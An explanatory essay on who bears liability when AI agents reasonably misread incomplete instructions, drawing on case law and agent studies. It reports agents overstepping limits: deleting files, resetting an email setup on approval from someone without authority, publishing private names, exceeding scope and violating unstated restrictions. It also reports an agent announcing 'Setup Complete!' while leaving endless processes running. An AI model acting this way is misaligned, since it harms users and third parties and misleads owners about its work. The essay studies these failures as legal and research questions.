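# Harms from AI agents that neither obeyed nor disobeyed their instructions

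## What it means for an agent neither to obey nor to disobey

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a command line. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. The agent usually fills the gaps in a way that suits the person who asked. Occasionally it fills them in a way the words allow, but somebody loses files, money or a reputation, an outcome nobody wanted or had in mind. The loss then falls on the company that built the agent, the business or person who put it to work, or the person it harmed.

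Two legal doctrines could free an agent's builders and users from liability. Under the doctrine of the intervening act, a court can treat a later event as the legal cause of the harm and clear whoever was careless earlier. Under the development-risk defence in European product liability law, a manufacturer avoids liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Both depend on what people could have known beforehand, so either might apply when an agent makes a surprising choice. It is much less clear whether the two produce sensible results when applied to the same event.

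### One task, three outcomes

Suppose a user types "free up space on my laptop". The agent empties the recycle bin, clears the browser's cache and removes installers for programs already on the machine. The user had roughly that in mind, so the agent obeyed.

Now suppose the user had added "but leave the Videos folder alone", and the agent deleted that folder anyway. Nearly everyone would call that disobedience, because the agent broke an explicit limit.

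An agent neither obeys nor disobeys when it does something that its instruction permits but the user doesn't want. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space and sets no limit. The agent sorts the folders by size, finds 80 gigabytes of video that nobody has opened for three years, and deletes it. Deleting big, unused files is an ordinary way to free up space, so the instruction permitted it. But the deleted video included the only copies of some recordings that the user's sister had stored there, which the user never meant to delete.

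Plain blunders fall outside this category. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry from February 2026 on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. The investor Nick Davidov alleged that he had asked it to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and that it deleted about 15 years of family photos. Apple's support staff later helped him recover them. According to a message from the agent, which Futurism quoted from a screenshot, a script had run a delete command on the wrong folder. If that is right, the agent deleted the photos by mistake, not because it interpreted "temporary Office files" as including them.

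An agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a working group of lawyers, warns that such explanations are generated text and may not match the process that produced the action. So it can be hard to tell a misreading from a slip, even with the full record.

### Three conditions, all of them contestable

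A case belongs in this category when the instruction did not settle what the agent should do, the agent interpreted it reasonably, and nobody foresaw the harm. No court uses this as a test. In a lawsuit, each condition would come up as part of some other argument, and which side had to prove it would depend on the claim.

Two papers describe ways an instruction can be open. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. "Free up space" leaves all three open. The agent could delete files, compress them or move them to online storage, it could pick any files, and it could stop at one gigabyte or a hundred. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguity, where the words support several reasonable readings, from missing information, where the words omit a requirement.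 It applies this distinction to a task's goal, context and constraints. An order to "clear out the old stuff" would be ambiguous about its object. The laptop instruction is missing a constraint, since nobody mentioned the sister's recordings.

Information outside an instruction's wording may fill a gap in it. Huang and colleagues count guidance given to the agent and the messages its tools return as places where task information can sit, and the agent would have learned a good deal from a folder named "Anna, only copy". Some limits also apply without being stated. When Huang and colleagues score their tests, they check the agent against the constraints of the fully specified task, even those they withheld from it. By that measure, deleting the sister's recordings counts as a violation. This is a sensible way to find out whether users get what they intended, but a poor test of disobedience,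 because it counts breaches of limits that the agent had no means of knowing. The instruction's words and the known circumstances are a better guide to whether the agent disobeyed.

Judging whether the agent acted reasonably involves two questions. The first is whether "free up space" could fairly be read to include deleting the videos. The second is whether it was fair to act on that reading without asking, given that deletion might be permanent. A human assistant could answer yes to the first and still call to check before deleting anything.

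It is also unclear whose understanding should set the standard. In the Singapore case of *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA discusses, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a technical glitch. The court had to decide whether the party that gained had known of the mistake. The majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program, while the dissenting judge asked whether a reasonable trader, knowing the circumstances, would have seen an obvious error. IMDA doubts that the majority's approach carries over to AI agents, which can make choices that no programmer or user considered. That leaves an outside standard based on how a sensible person given the same task and facts would have understood the task.

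Whether the sister argues that the agent's reading was reasonable depends on whom she sues. If she sues the company that built the agent, she will call the reading absurd and a sign of poor testing, and the company will call it a fair response to a careless instruction. If she sues the user, she will blame the careless instruction and the user will call the reading absurd. She also starts with little evidence, because the instruction and the record of the agent's actions are on the user's laptop or the company's servers.

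The third condition, that nobody foresaw the result, is the easiest to dispute. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Anthropic Claude Cowork*, Anthropic warned at Cowork's launch that the agent might misinterpret instructions and take destructive actions such as deleting files, and it urged users to keep separate backups. Dartmouth's help page *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* lists among the product's safeguards that it always requires permission before permanently deleting files. Anthropic had therefore foreseen that the agent might delete files after misreading instructions. Nobody had foreseen the loss of one particular folder, but people rarely foresee accidents in that much detail.

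Whether anyone actually foresaw the harm does not decide a negligence claim or a development-risk defence. In negligence, the claimant must prove that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen it. Under the development-risk defence, the manufacturer must prove that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

### Who can bear the loss

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, starts from the fact that AI systems have no legal personality. They cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Victims bear the loss themselves unless they can find a human or a company that is liable. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for harm for which no person or company is liable, and adds that a gap is not automatically a fault in the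 law. A lot of harm that humans cause also goes uncompensated.

Parliaments could give AI agents legal personality. Legal systems have already given a form of it to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. The European Parliament raised the idea for robots in 2017, but a group of experts objected in an open letter and nothing further came of it. The Law Commission presents legal personality as a radical option for discussion and thinks current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it. It would not obviously help the sister, because an agent with no money could not pay her unless it were also required to hold assets or insurance.

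That leaves the people and companies around the agent. IMDA's working group sorted them into the following roles.

| Party | Role | In the laptop task |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model that does the planning | The company behind the language model |
| Tooling provider | Supplies tools that the agent can call | The maker of the component that lists and deletes files |
| Platform provider | Supplies a platform on which others build agents | The host of the building kit, if the agent came from one |
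| System provider | Builds the agent out of a model and tools | The company that offers the laptop assistant |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in an organisation | Nobody, unless an employer installed it |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The laptop's owner |
| Third party | Suffers harm without a contract with those who built or used the agent | The sister |

One company can fill several roles. For example, Anthropic trains Claude and also sells Cowork. The word "developer" on its own can mean whoever builds the model or whoever builds the agent. The Law Commission's list has more upstream roles, with separate firms that gather training data or adapt a finished model to a particular job.

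According to IMDA, of the parties in this chain, the model developer has the most influence over how the agent behaves but knows the least about where it will be used, while the user knows the situation but can hardly change the agent's basic behaviour. Contracts can divide the risk between the parties who sign them, often in favour of the stronger one, but they generally give a third party nothing to enforce. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that a driver who chooses an autonomous car has some say over the risk, whereas a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved has none. The laptop's owner is in a position like the driver's, and the sister is closer to the patient.

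Lawyers disagree about how much this strains existing law. Many scholars think that the unpredictability of AI breaks the usual rules on causation. Herbosch argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that the law of civil wrongs needs adjustments, chiefly for very complex systems, rather than an overhaul. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a similarly confident view of English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, its July 2026 legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the statement's drafters regard English law as flexible enough to absorb new technology. Most of IMDA's working group also expected the common law to handle many cases. They worried more about the cost of proof and about cases in which everyone took proper care and the agent still did harm.

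### The steps of a negligence claim

A person is liable in negligence if they owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused that person harm. The claimant has to prove each of these elements on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

The claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. Under Singapore's rules, which IMDA sets out and which resemble those of other common law countries, a duty requires that the damage was reasonably foreseeable, that the claimant and defendant had a close enough relationship, and that there is no policy reason against imposing the duty. A claim can therefore fail at this first step if the damage was unforeseeable. For a company that sells a general-purpose agent to the public, a close enough relationship may be harder to prove than foreseeability, since a duty to everyone the agent might affect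 would be almost a duty to the whole world.

The claimant must then show breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Foreseeability matters here too, because reasonable people guard against risks they can anticipate, but it is not enough to prove breach. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot, built to avoid harming people and heavily tested, that injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The Law Commission reasons that the injury was foreseeable, however unlikely, because the robot moves about the same rooms as the child. With AI, it remarks, "unexpected outcomes are expected". But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty and owe no damages.

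A defendant's conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened but for that conduct. Foresight is irrelevant to this test. The difficulty is proving factual cause, because an agent's behaviour results from its training, the system built around it and the user's instruction together, and members of IMDA's group doubted that a claimant could always separate their effects.

Even if factual cause is established, the defendant can argue that an intervening act broke the chain between the careless conduct and the harm. The Law Commission describes such an act as something unconnected with the defendant's conduct that would make it unjustifiable to hold the defendant responsible for the outcome. It expects some defendants to argue that an AI system's unpredicted output was an intervening act. If that argument succeeds, the defendant escapes liability because the output was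 unforeseeable.

Remoteness is the last test. A careless person is liable only for kinds of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, but the way the harm happened generally need not have been foreseeable. In the laptop task, the kind of harm would be the loss of somebody's files, and the way it happened would be the agent picking them by size and age.

### The steps of a product liability claim

Product liability is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The model for product liability here is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Only natural persons can claim for their injuries under it, so a company that loses its data needs another legal basis for a claim.

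The claim must concern a product, which the directive defines to include software. Free and open-source software that is not part of a commercial activity is exempt. The product must also be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeability is therefore part of the test for a defect, but it mainly concerns how people will use the product and what they will connect to it.

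The damage must be of a listed type: death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself and things used exclusively for work, or the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. The claimant must also prove that the defect caused the damage. In some situations courts must presume a defect, a causal link or both, for instance where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the unproven element is likely. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive has no equivalent of remoteness, which separately asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable.

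The defendant must then prove any defence. A manufacturer can show that it never put the product on the market, or that the defect probably arose afterwards, although it cannot use the second defence for software still under its control. Unforeseeability matters mainly in the development-risk defence, which depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a manufacturer cannot rely on simply not having thought of the problem.

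This kind of claim is not available everywhere. IMDA notes that Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods", which probably excludes software supplied on its own, and the Law Commission has a pending project on product liability.

The two claims also differ in that foreseeability in negligence concerns the harm, while the development-risk defence concerns the defect that caused it. For example, the company might not have imagined that its agent would erase a stranger's family recordings, even though an afternoon of testing would have revealed that the agent deletes large old folders without asking.

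## Ambiguous orders to a human agent in Ireland v Livingston (1872)

English judges had to decide who pays for a reasonable misreading of instructions long before people could delegate work to software. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Ireland v Livingston*, a dispute about a cargo of sugar. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The principal in this case was Joseph Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, and his agents were George Ireland and his partners, who bought sugar in Mauritius on commission.

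Livingston wrote to the firm that importing cane sugar might be profitable if the European beet harvest was poor. He set a maximum price and told the firm that it could ship him 500 tons, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if this helped it to find a suitable vessel. Sellers on the island offered sugar in small lots, so the firm had to buy from several of them. It bought a little under 400 tons within the price limit and sent it to England on one ship. Livingston refused to accept it.

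Livingston had wanted a single cargo of 500 tons, give or take 50, so a shipment of under 450 tons was not what he had ordered. His wording gives this reading some support, because he wrote of one vessel, and a margin of 50 tons has little point if any quantity will do. The firm took 500 tons as roughly the most he wanted, to be made up of whatever it could get at his price. The price limit supports the firm's reading, since a buyer who collects sugar lot by lot can't know at the start whether the price will hold for the whole amount.

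The Court of Queen's Bench decided for the firm, the Court of Exchequer Chamber reversed that decision, and in April 1872 the House of Lords decided for the firm again, so Livingston had to accept the sugar. In the rule that later courts quote, Lord Chelmsford said that if an order can bear two meanings and the agent in good faith acts on one of them, the principal cannot "repudiate the act as unauthorized" because he meant the other. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that the principal had caused the misunderstanding and should have written more clearly.

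The firm's status as an agent mattered because it had also bought the sugar and invoiced Livingston for it, as a seller would, and a seller who promises 500 tons and delivers fewer than 400 has broken the contract. Mr Justice Blackburn, one of the judges who advised the House of Lords, explained that an exporter is often an agent who merely accepts an order and undertakes to use due diligence in filling it. A court in Ceylon later quoted this passage in *Vaitalingham v Holland Colombo Trading Society*, which concerned an order for 1,200 barrels of cement, specified as 500 in March, 350 in April and 350 in May. Livingston could have avoided the dispute by ordering his sugar in the same way.

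The rule works against whoever chose the unclear words, who is not always the principal. In the American case *Kinnear v. Powell*, a claimant said that the defendants' language had led him to expect one set of freight terms, with most of a cargo going to Bombay and some to Calcutta, but that the contract for the ship contained another. He put his loss at $2,655.24. The court, citing *Ireland v Livingston*, remarked that the defendants would not have been liable if the disputed phrase had been in the claimant's instructions to them, but the phrase was their own.

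### When the agent should ask

The firm in Mauritius had little choice but to guess what the order meant. The island had no telegraph link to Britain, so getting an answer by sea would have taken months, while the price of sugar changed. A guess was therefore easier to excuse than it would be today.

The Court of Appeal took account of the change in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore using a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay when it receives the right documents. The buyers then heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and they persuaded an Indian court to stop their bank from paying. Another bank sued in England for the money. Lord Justice Robert Goff considered whether a bank that has acted on its own interpretation of ambiguous documents can rely on *Ireland v Livingston*. He said that the bank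 must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. He added that if the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself and time permits, it may well be right for an agent to ask the principal first, especially with modern communications.

Lord Justice Goff put this cautiously, and it is better understood as a limit on the agent's protection than as a separate duty to ask. An agent who could easily have asked what an order meant, but didn't, may no longer be able to rely on its ambiguity as a defence.

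This limit would probably decide the case of a human assistant who is told to "free up space on my laptop" and finds 80 gigabytes of old video. The assistant knows that the instruction doesn't settle whether to delete the videos, that deletion may be permanent, and that asking the owner would take a minute. Deleting them anyway is hard to defend as reasonable, even if "free up space" can fairly be read to cover them. Unlike in Lord Justice Goff's example, the ambiguity is not on the face of the instruction and appears only when the assistant finds the videos, but his broader test of reasonableness in all the circumstances should still apply.

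A duty to ask about every gap would be useless, though. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that anticipating every scenario when writing a task would be impractical. All instructions are therefore incomplete to some degree, and an assistant who asked about each omission would take up more of the owner's time than the task itself. The assistant needs to notice the gaps where a wrong guess would do serious damage. People vary in this ability, and so do AI agents. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents ask and how often they guess.

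### The American rule

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook, gives the rule on ambiguous orders. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's "manifestations" (words and conduct) designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understood the principal when deciding how to act.

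Section 2.02 also defines a reasonable interpretation. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning prevails, even if the principal expressed it badly. Otherwise, an interpretation is reasonable if a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the principal that way, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

This approach puts less weight than Lord Chelmsford's rule on whether the words have two meanings, and more on what the principal was trying to achieve. It would probably have produced the same result in the sugar case. Livingston hoped to profit from a shortage of beet sugar, and a smaller cargo bought within his price limit served that purpose. The firm would have lost if it had known that he had a buyer waiting for exactly 500 tons.

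An agent's authority to do things incidental to a task can extend quite far. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that those terms bound the homeowners, who had never seen them, because opening the packages was part of the job they had given the roofers.

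An agent's freedom to interpret an order has limits. Open Casebook asks whether an order to fix the brakes would authorise an agent to set up a laboratory to research new braking technology. In another example, an assistant buys the boss a $5 coffee because of a magazine article and has the seller bill the boss. Open Casebook concludes that the assistant probably lacked actual authority, since the idea came from the article and not from anything the boss had said or done.

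The coffee example raises a problem for AI agents. An agent learns what people usually want when they ask for more disk space largely from training on text written by other people. Some of this is general knowledge that any competent assistant would have, and section 2.02 allows for context. But if the agent deletes the videos because most people don't miss files they haven't opened for three years, its grounds resemble the magazine article.

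### Why the rule does not carry over to software

Agency rules cannot be applied directly to software under the Restatement, whose comments state that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal in the legal sense. Programs are instruments of the people who use them, and if a program malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. The American Law Institute published this long before language models could be given access to users' files, but the objection still holds. Gabison and Xian note that agency requires both sides to agree, and AI agents cannot meaningfully agree to anything. IMDA's working group briefly considered whether agency rules could make a business liable for its software's actions because it had authorised them, then chose to concentrate on contract and negligence.

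Courts could still apply the rule to programs by analogy, but it was designed to solve a different problem. Ireland's firm had bought the sugar and stood to lose the price if Livingston could refuse the cargo. The rule shifted that loss to the person who had written the unclear order. A program has spent no money of its own, earns no commission and cannot owe damages, so it has no loss to shift.

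The company that built the agent has much more to gain from the analogy. It could argue that the instruction was ambiguous, that its product acted on one of the possible meanings, and that the user should have been clearer. This argument has some force when a user gave a careless order to a well-designed product. But Livingston was a merchant writing to other merchants in a trade that both sides knew. A company that advertises its software as able to understand ordinary requests invites customers to leave out details, and it is better placed than they are to make the software ask for clarification.

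The requirement of good faith also has no obvious counterpart for software. A court can hear evidence about what a person thought an order meant. With a program, it would have to ask whether the reading was reasonable given the information available to the program. A court could answer that question, but it covers only part of what Lord Chelmsford required. *Secretarial practice*, a manual that applies his rule to powers of attorney, adds that the holder of an ambiguous power may adopt the interpretation that seems best, provided that he does so "consistently". Gabison and Xian list instability as a known weakness of language models, which can behave differently when given the same prompt twice. If an agent would have archived the videos one day and deleted them the next, it is hard to say that it had adopted an interpretation.

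### What the rule leaves open for third parties

*Ireland v Livingston* settled a dispute between a principal and his agents, but outsiders who have dealt with an agent can sometimes benefit from it too. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia considered a document that gave agents authority in terms that mentioned their principals' approval. The court held that the document could reasonably be read as letting the agents make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the principals objected. If the other side had acted on that reading and the principals had not objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the principals had agreed.

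A third party can also rely on apparent authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did, whereas actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes. A supplier who receives an order from a company's purchasing agent may therefore be able to enforce it, even if the company had privately told the agent not to buy.

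None of this helps someone who never dealt with the agent. The sister whose recordings were on the laptop had no belief about anyone's authority and made no contract, so she would have to bring her claim under tort law, as would a person whom an agent attacks in public.

If a human assistant had deleted the recordings, the sister might have claims under the Restatement against both the assistant and the laptop's owner. An agent who wrongs a third party is personally liable, even when acting on the principal's orders. The principal is also liable if the wrongful act was within the agent's actual authority. If the assistant interpreted the owner's instructions reasonably, the deletion was within the assistant's authority. This protects the assistant against the owner, but it also helps the sister hold the owner responsible.

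With an AI agent, neither claim works as it stands, because a program cannot commit a legal wrong for which its owner could be liable. Gabison and Xian look to the owner's own conduct instead. In American law, a principal can be negligent in selecting or supervising an agent, and they apply both ideas to AI agents. They also suggest that a negligence rule, potentially with liability for the agent's conduct as well as one's own, may suit AI agents better as they become more autonomous and more like services than products. To hold the owner liable for the agent's conduct, a court would have to judge the software's behaviour as though it were a person's, an approach the Restatement's comment does not take.

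### Trading programs in Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a similar problem, but software had made the decision. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it (standing offers that keep a market liquid). B2C2 traded there using software that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself. The software calculated its prices from the best orders on the exchange. In case there were no orders, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of the cryptocurrency ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

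On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its trading program, which stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the exchange ran short of orders. Its system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was eventually B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, citing Quoine's terms, which said that a completed order was irreversible.

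Quoine's main defence was that the trades rested on a mistake. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. In Singapore, it can also do so if the other side behaved unconscionably and should have known about the mistake. Four of the five judges rejected this defence because they thought the customers had been mistaken only about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the trades. They also considered what B2C2 had known, in case they were wrong about this.

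No human at B2C2 knew that the trades were happening, so the majority had to decide whose knowledge to examine. Boonen's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore reasoned that a court could trace the price to the person who had programmed it and ask why he had done so. It asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept such a price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. He did not need to have predicted the particular mistake. The majority would also count knowledge gained later, if he or anyone else running the software had learned of a problem before the trades and left the software running to take advantage.

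Boonen passed this test. He had known that the software might use the fallback price, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. He had chosen it mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had lowered it twice, first from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought this email came too late to matter and did not look like the reaction of a man who had planned to profit from a fault.

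Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented and considered the email the most important document in the case. Boonen had seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as any trader would have. Lord Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He added that the result should be the same if nobody had been careless, for instance if a mouse had eaten through a cable linking the exchange to Quoine's trading program.

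The majority called such a test artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to check the trades before they took effect. This resembles Lord Chelmsford's reasoning about the sugar, that people who choose an imprecise or automatic way of dealing have to accept what it produces. IMDA sees a similar problem with the dissent, since traders would have less certainty if a contract's survival depended on what a court later considered commercially reasonable.

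The majority's test is much harder to apply to an AI model. The trial judge anticipated this and said the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own". In *Quoine*, the number 10 was in the code, and the person who put it there could explain it in court. Suppose instead that B2C2 had told an AI agent to keep offering sensible prices when the market was thin, and the agent had settled on 10. The people who trained the model would probably never have thought about ether prices on a small exchange, and Boonen would have left the number open. Nobody would have chosen the price with any knowledge of who might accept it, so B2C2 would pass the majority's test nearly every time. IMDA worries that a business with control over an agent could escape responsibility in this way because the agent did something unexpected.

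A court could soften the test by asking about knowledge more generally, as the majority did when it looked for a type of mistake. B2C2 might well know that its agent sometimes picks strange prices. But the test also requires an attempt to exploit the mistake, and a general awareness that agents are unreliable falls well short of that. The timing rule is also a problem because, for the period after programming, the majority looked to knowledge that someone had actually acquired, which makes a firm that never checks its agent safer than one that does.

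Lord Mance's test has neither difficulty, because it depends on the trade and the state of the market, not on who wrote what. But it needs a standard by which the result is obviously wrong. A price 250 times the market rate is obviously wrong, but reasonable people could disagree about whether to keep old videos. The test also only allows a transaction to be undone. That would have been enough for Quoine's customers, whose bitcoin could be returned the next day, but it would not help someone whose only copies of their videos are gone.

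## What tests show about agents given incomplete instructions

Researchers can test AI agents by giving them an incomplete instruction, letting them work on a copy of a computer system that nobody depends on, and checking what they changed. Repeating the test lets researchers count how often agents respond in a particular way. Some researchers have also given agents working email accounts and watched them for days. Those observations don't produce reliable rates, but they show in detail how an ordinary request can lead to damage.

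### Three requests from *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and a command line. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own rented machine, an email account, an account on the chat service Discord, unrestricted access to the command line, and permission to rewrite its own operating instructions. Each had an owner who had set it up, but other people could also send it messages.

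The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and many of the eleven case studies involve impersonation, planted instructions or attempts to extract private data. But a few began with requests an ordinary user might make.

In one test, Natalie Shapira sent a made-up password to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and asked it to keep the secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete her message. Its email program had no delete command, and she had not said how to remove the message otherwise or what to leave alone. Ash listed some options, including a reset of the whole account, which it warned would delete every email. She chose the reset and approved it twice more when Ash raised it again. The reset wiped the email set-up on Ash's machine, which the owner, Chris Wendler, had to reinstall by hand, but the message with the password was still on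 the email provider's server. Shapira and colleagues later call this the deletion of the owner's entire mail server, which overstates the loss.

Ash checked before acting, as Lord Justice Goff thought an agent might have to, but with the wrong person. The account was Wendler's, so nobody else had the authority to approve the action. Shapira and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the makers of the framework or the company behind the model.

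A day later Wendler asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, without saying what to leave out. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, telling readers about the secret. Shapira and colleagues also describe a post about Ash's email contacts that named six researchers without their consent, one of whom complained publicly about the breach of privacy. It is unclear whether Wendler's request produced the version with the names. Ash posted and removed several versions, and the paper describes the post in one place as a one-day summary requested by the owner, and in another as an autonomous report on a week of emails.

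If the request did lead to the names, this episode fits the category better than the email reset does. A summary of someone's emails naturally mentions the people they wrote to, and nobody had told Ash to leave them out. A careful human assistant would probably have noticed that the emails were private and the website was public. Like the sister in the laptop example, the six researchers had not given the instruction and could not have improved it.

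In the third request, a tester asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor the file in case it became out of date. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, gave neither a stopping point, and reported "Setup Complete!" The owner lost some computing capacity, but nobody measured how much. When the tester asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly said that this would waste resources and leave programs that would be hard to stop later. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

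The tester had designed this request to produce an endless loop, and "monitor" often means to keep watching indefinitely, so Ash's reading was defensible. In an earlier attempt, the tester had asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. That instruction included a stopping condition, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In a later attempt, the tester told Ash and another agent to answer each other's messages, always with a follow-up question. They were still doing this at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That is closer to plain obedience, since the instruction called for another message every time.

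Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough. They did not try to estimate how often agents behave like this. Their agents had far more freedom than a cautious company would allow, and ran on software that was still unreliable. Even when given the chance to work on their own, the agents mostly went back to their owners for detailed directions rather than going beyond their instructions.

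### How often agents guess

Rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a fixed method. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released an early benchmark for this problem, ToolEmu, in 2023. They built its tests around underspecified instructions and used a language model to simulate the tools, so they could try out risky tasks without building real systems. Shapira and colleagues point out that a simulated tool may not respond as the real one would, and that there is no actual system to inspect afterwards for damage.

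Later researchers mostly let agents change real files or close imitations of real services, then compared the system before and after. Ji and colleagues took 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each, 2,208 in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. Five agents, each combining a model with a harness (the program that runs the model's commands), worked through the instructions with no human approving their actions.

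When these agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract presents this range as a share of all runs, but including the runs in which the agent took no action lowers the share to 27.0–46.3%. That is still high for work on systems that a business relies on.

The most important missing detail was which object to act on. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were correct in every respect when the instruction named the object exactly, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would have reached shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).

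That last result makes it harder to defend an agent's guess as reasonable in all the circumstances. A human assistant who is unsure which folder to delete would hesitate longer over the only copy of something. However, Ji and colleagues allow only one correct action for each task, so some of the errors they count may have been defensible choices.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the instruction said what the agent was authorised to do. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code went beyond its task 17.1% of the time when the instruction left this out, and never when it was included. Tests that spell out the limits can therefore make an agent look safer than it would be with a user who doesn't mention them.

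Huang and colleagues found a much larger effect in 20,160 runs on 48 tasks. Agents given the full instruction finished the task in 77.0% of runs and respected the restrictions in 98.7%. When the instruction left out the restrictions, agents finished about as often but respected them in only 4.7% of runs. This was not disobedience, because nobody had stated the limits. The researchers had deliberately placed forbidden tools within reach, but the results still show that agents rarely work out from their surroundings what a user forgot to prohibit. The user might not notice the violations, because the agents finish the task about as often either way.

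*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that finish a task but cause damage that goes unnoticed. In one task, the user wants a program that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, so that a second run would have nothing to add, though the user had never asked it to change that file. On average, four recent models completed 95.1% of 150 such tasks, but completed only 37.0% without causing the harm the researchers were checking for.

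These 150 tasks are weak evidence of how often harm occurs in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite ordinary tasks until a weaker agent caused damage, then kept the best of the results. Some of the rewritten instructions give the agent extra discretion rather than omitting anything.

To check the tasks, three people assessed a sample of 50 candidates, including whether the harm was outside what the user would expect on a reasonable reading of the instructions. They agreed only moderately on whether the candidates were valid, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If people with written guidelines and plenty of time disagree this much, judges applying a standard of reasonable interpretation can expect some hard cases.

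### What agents gain by asking

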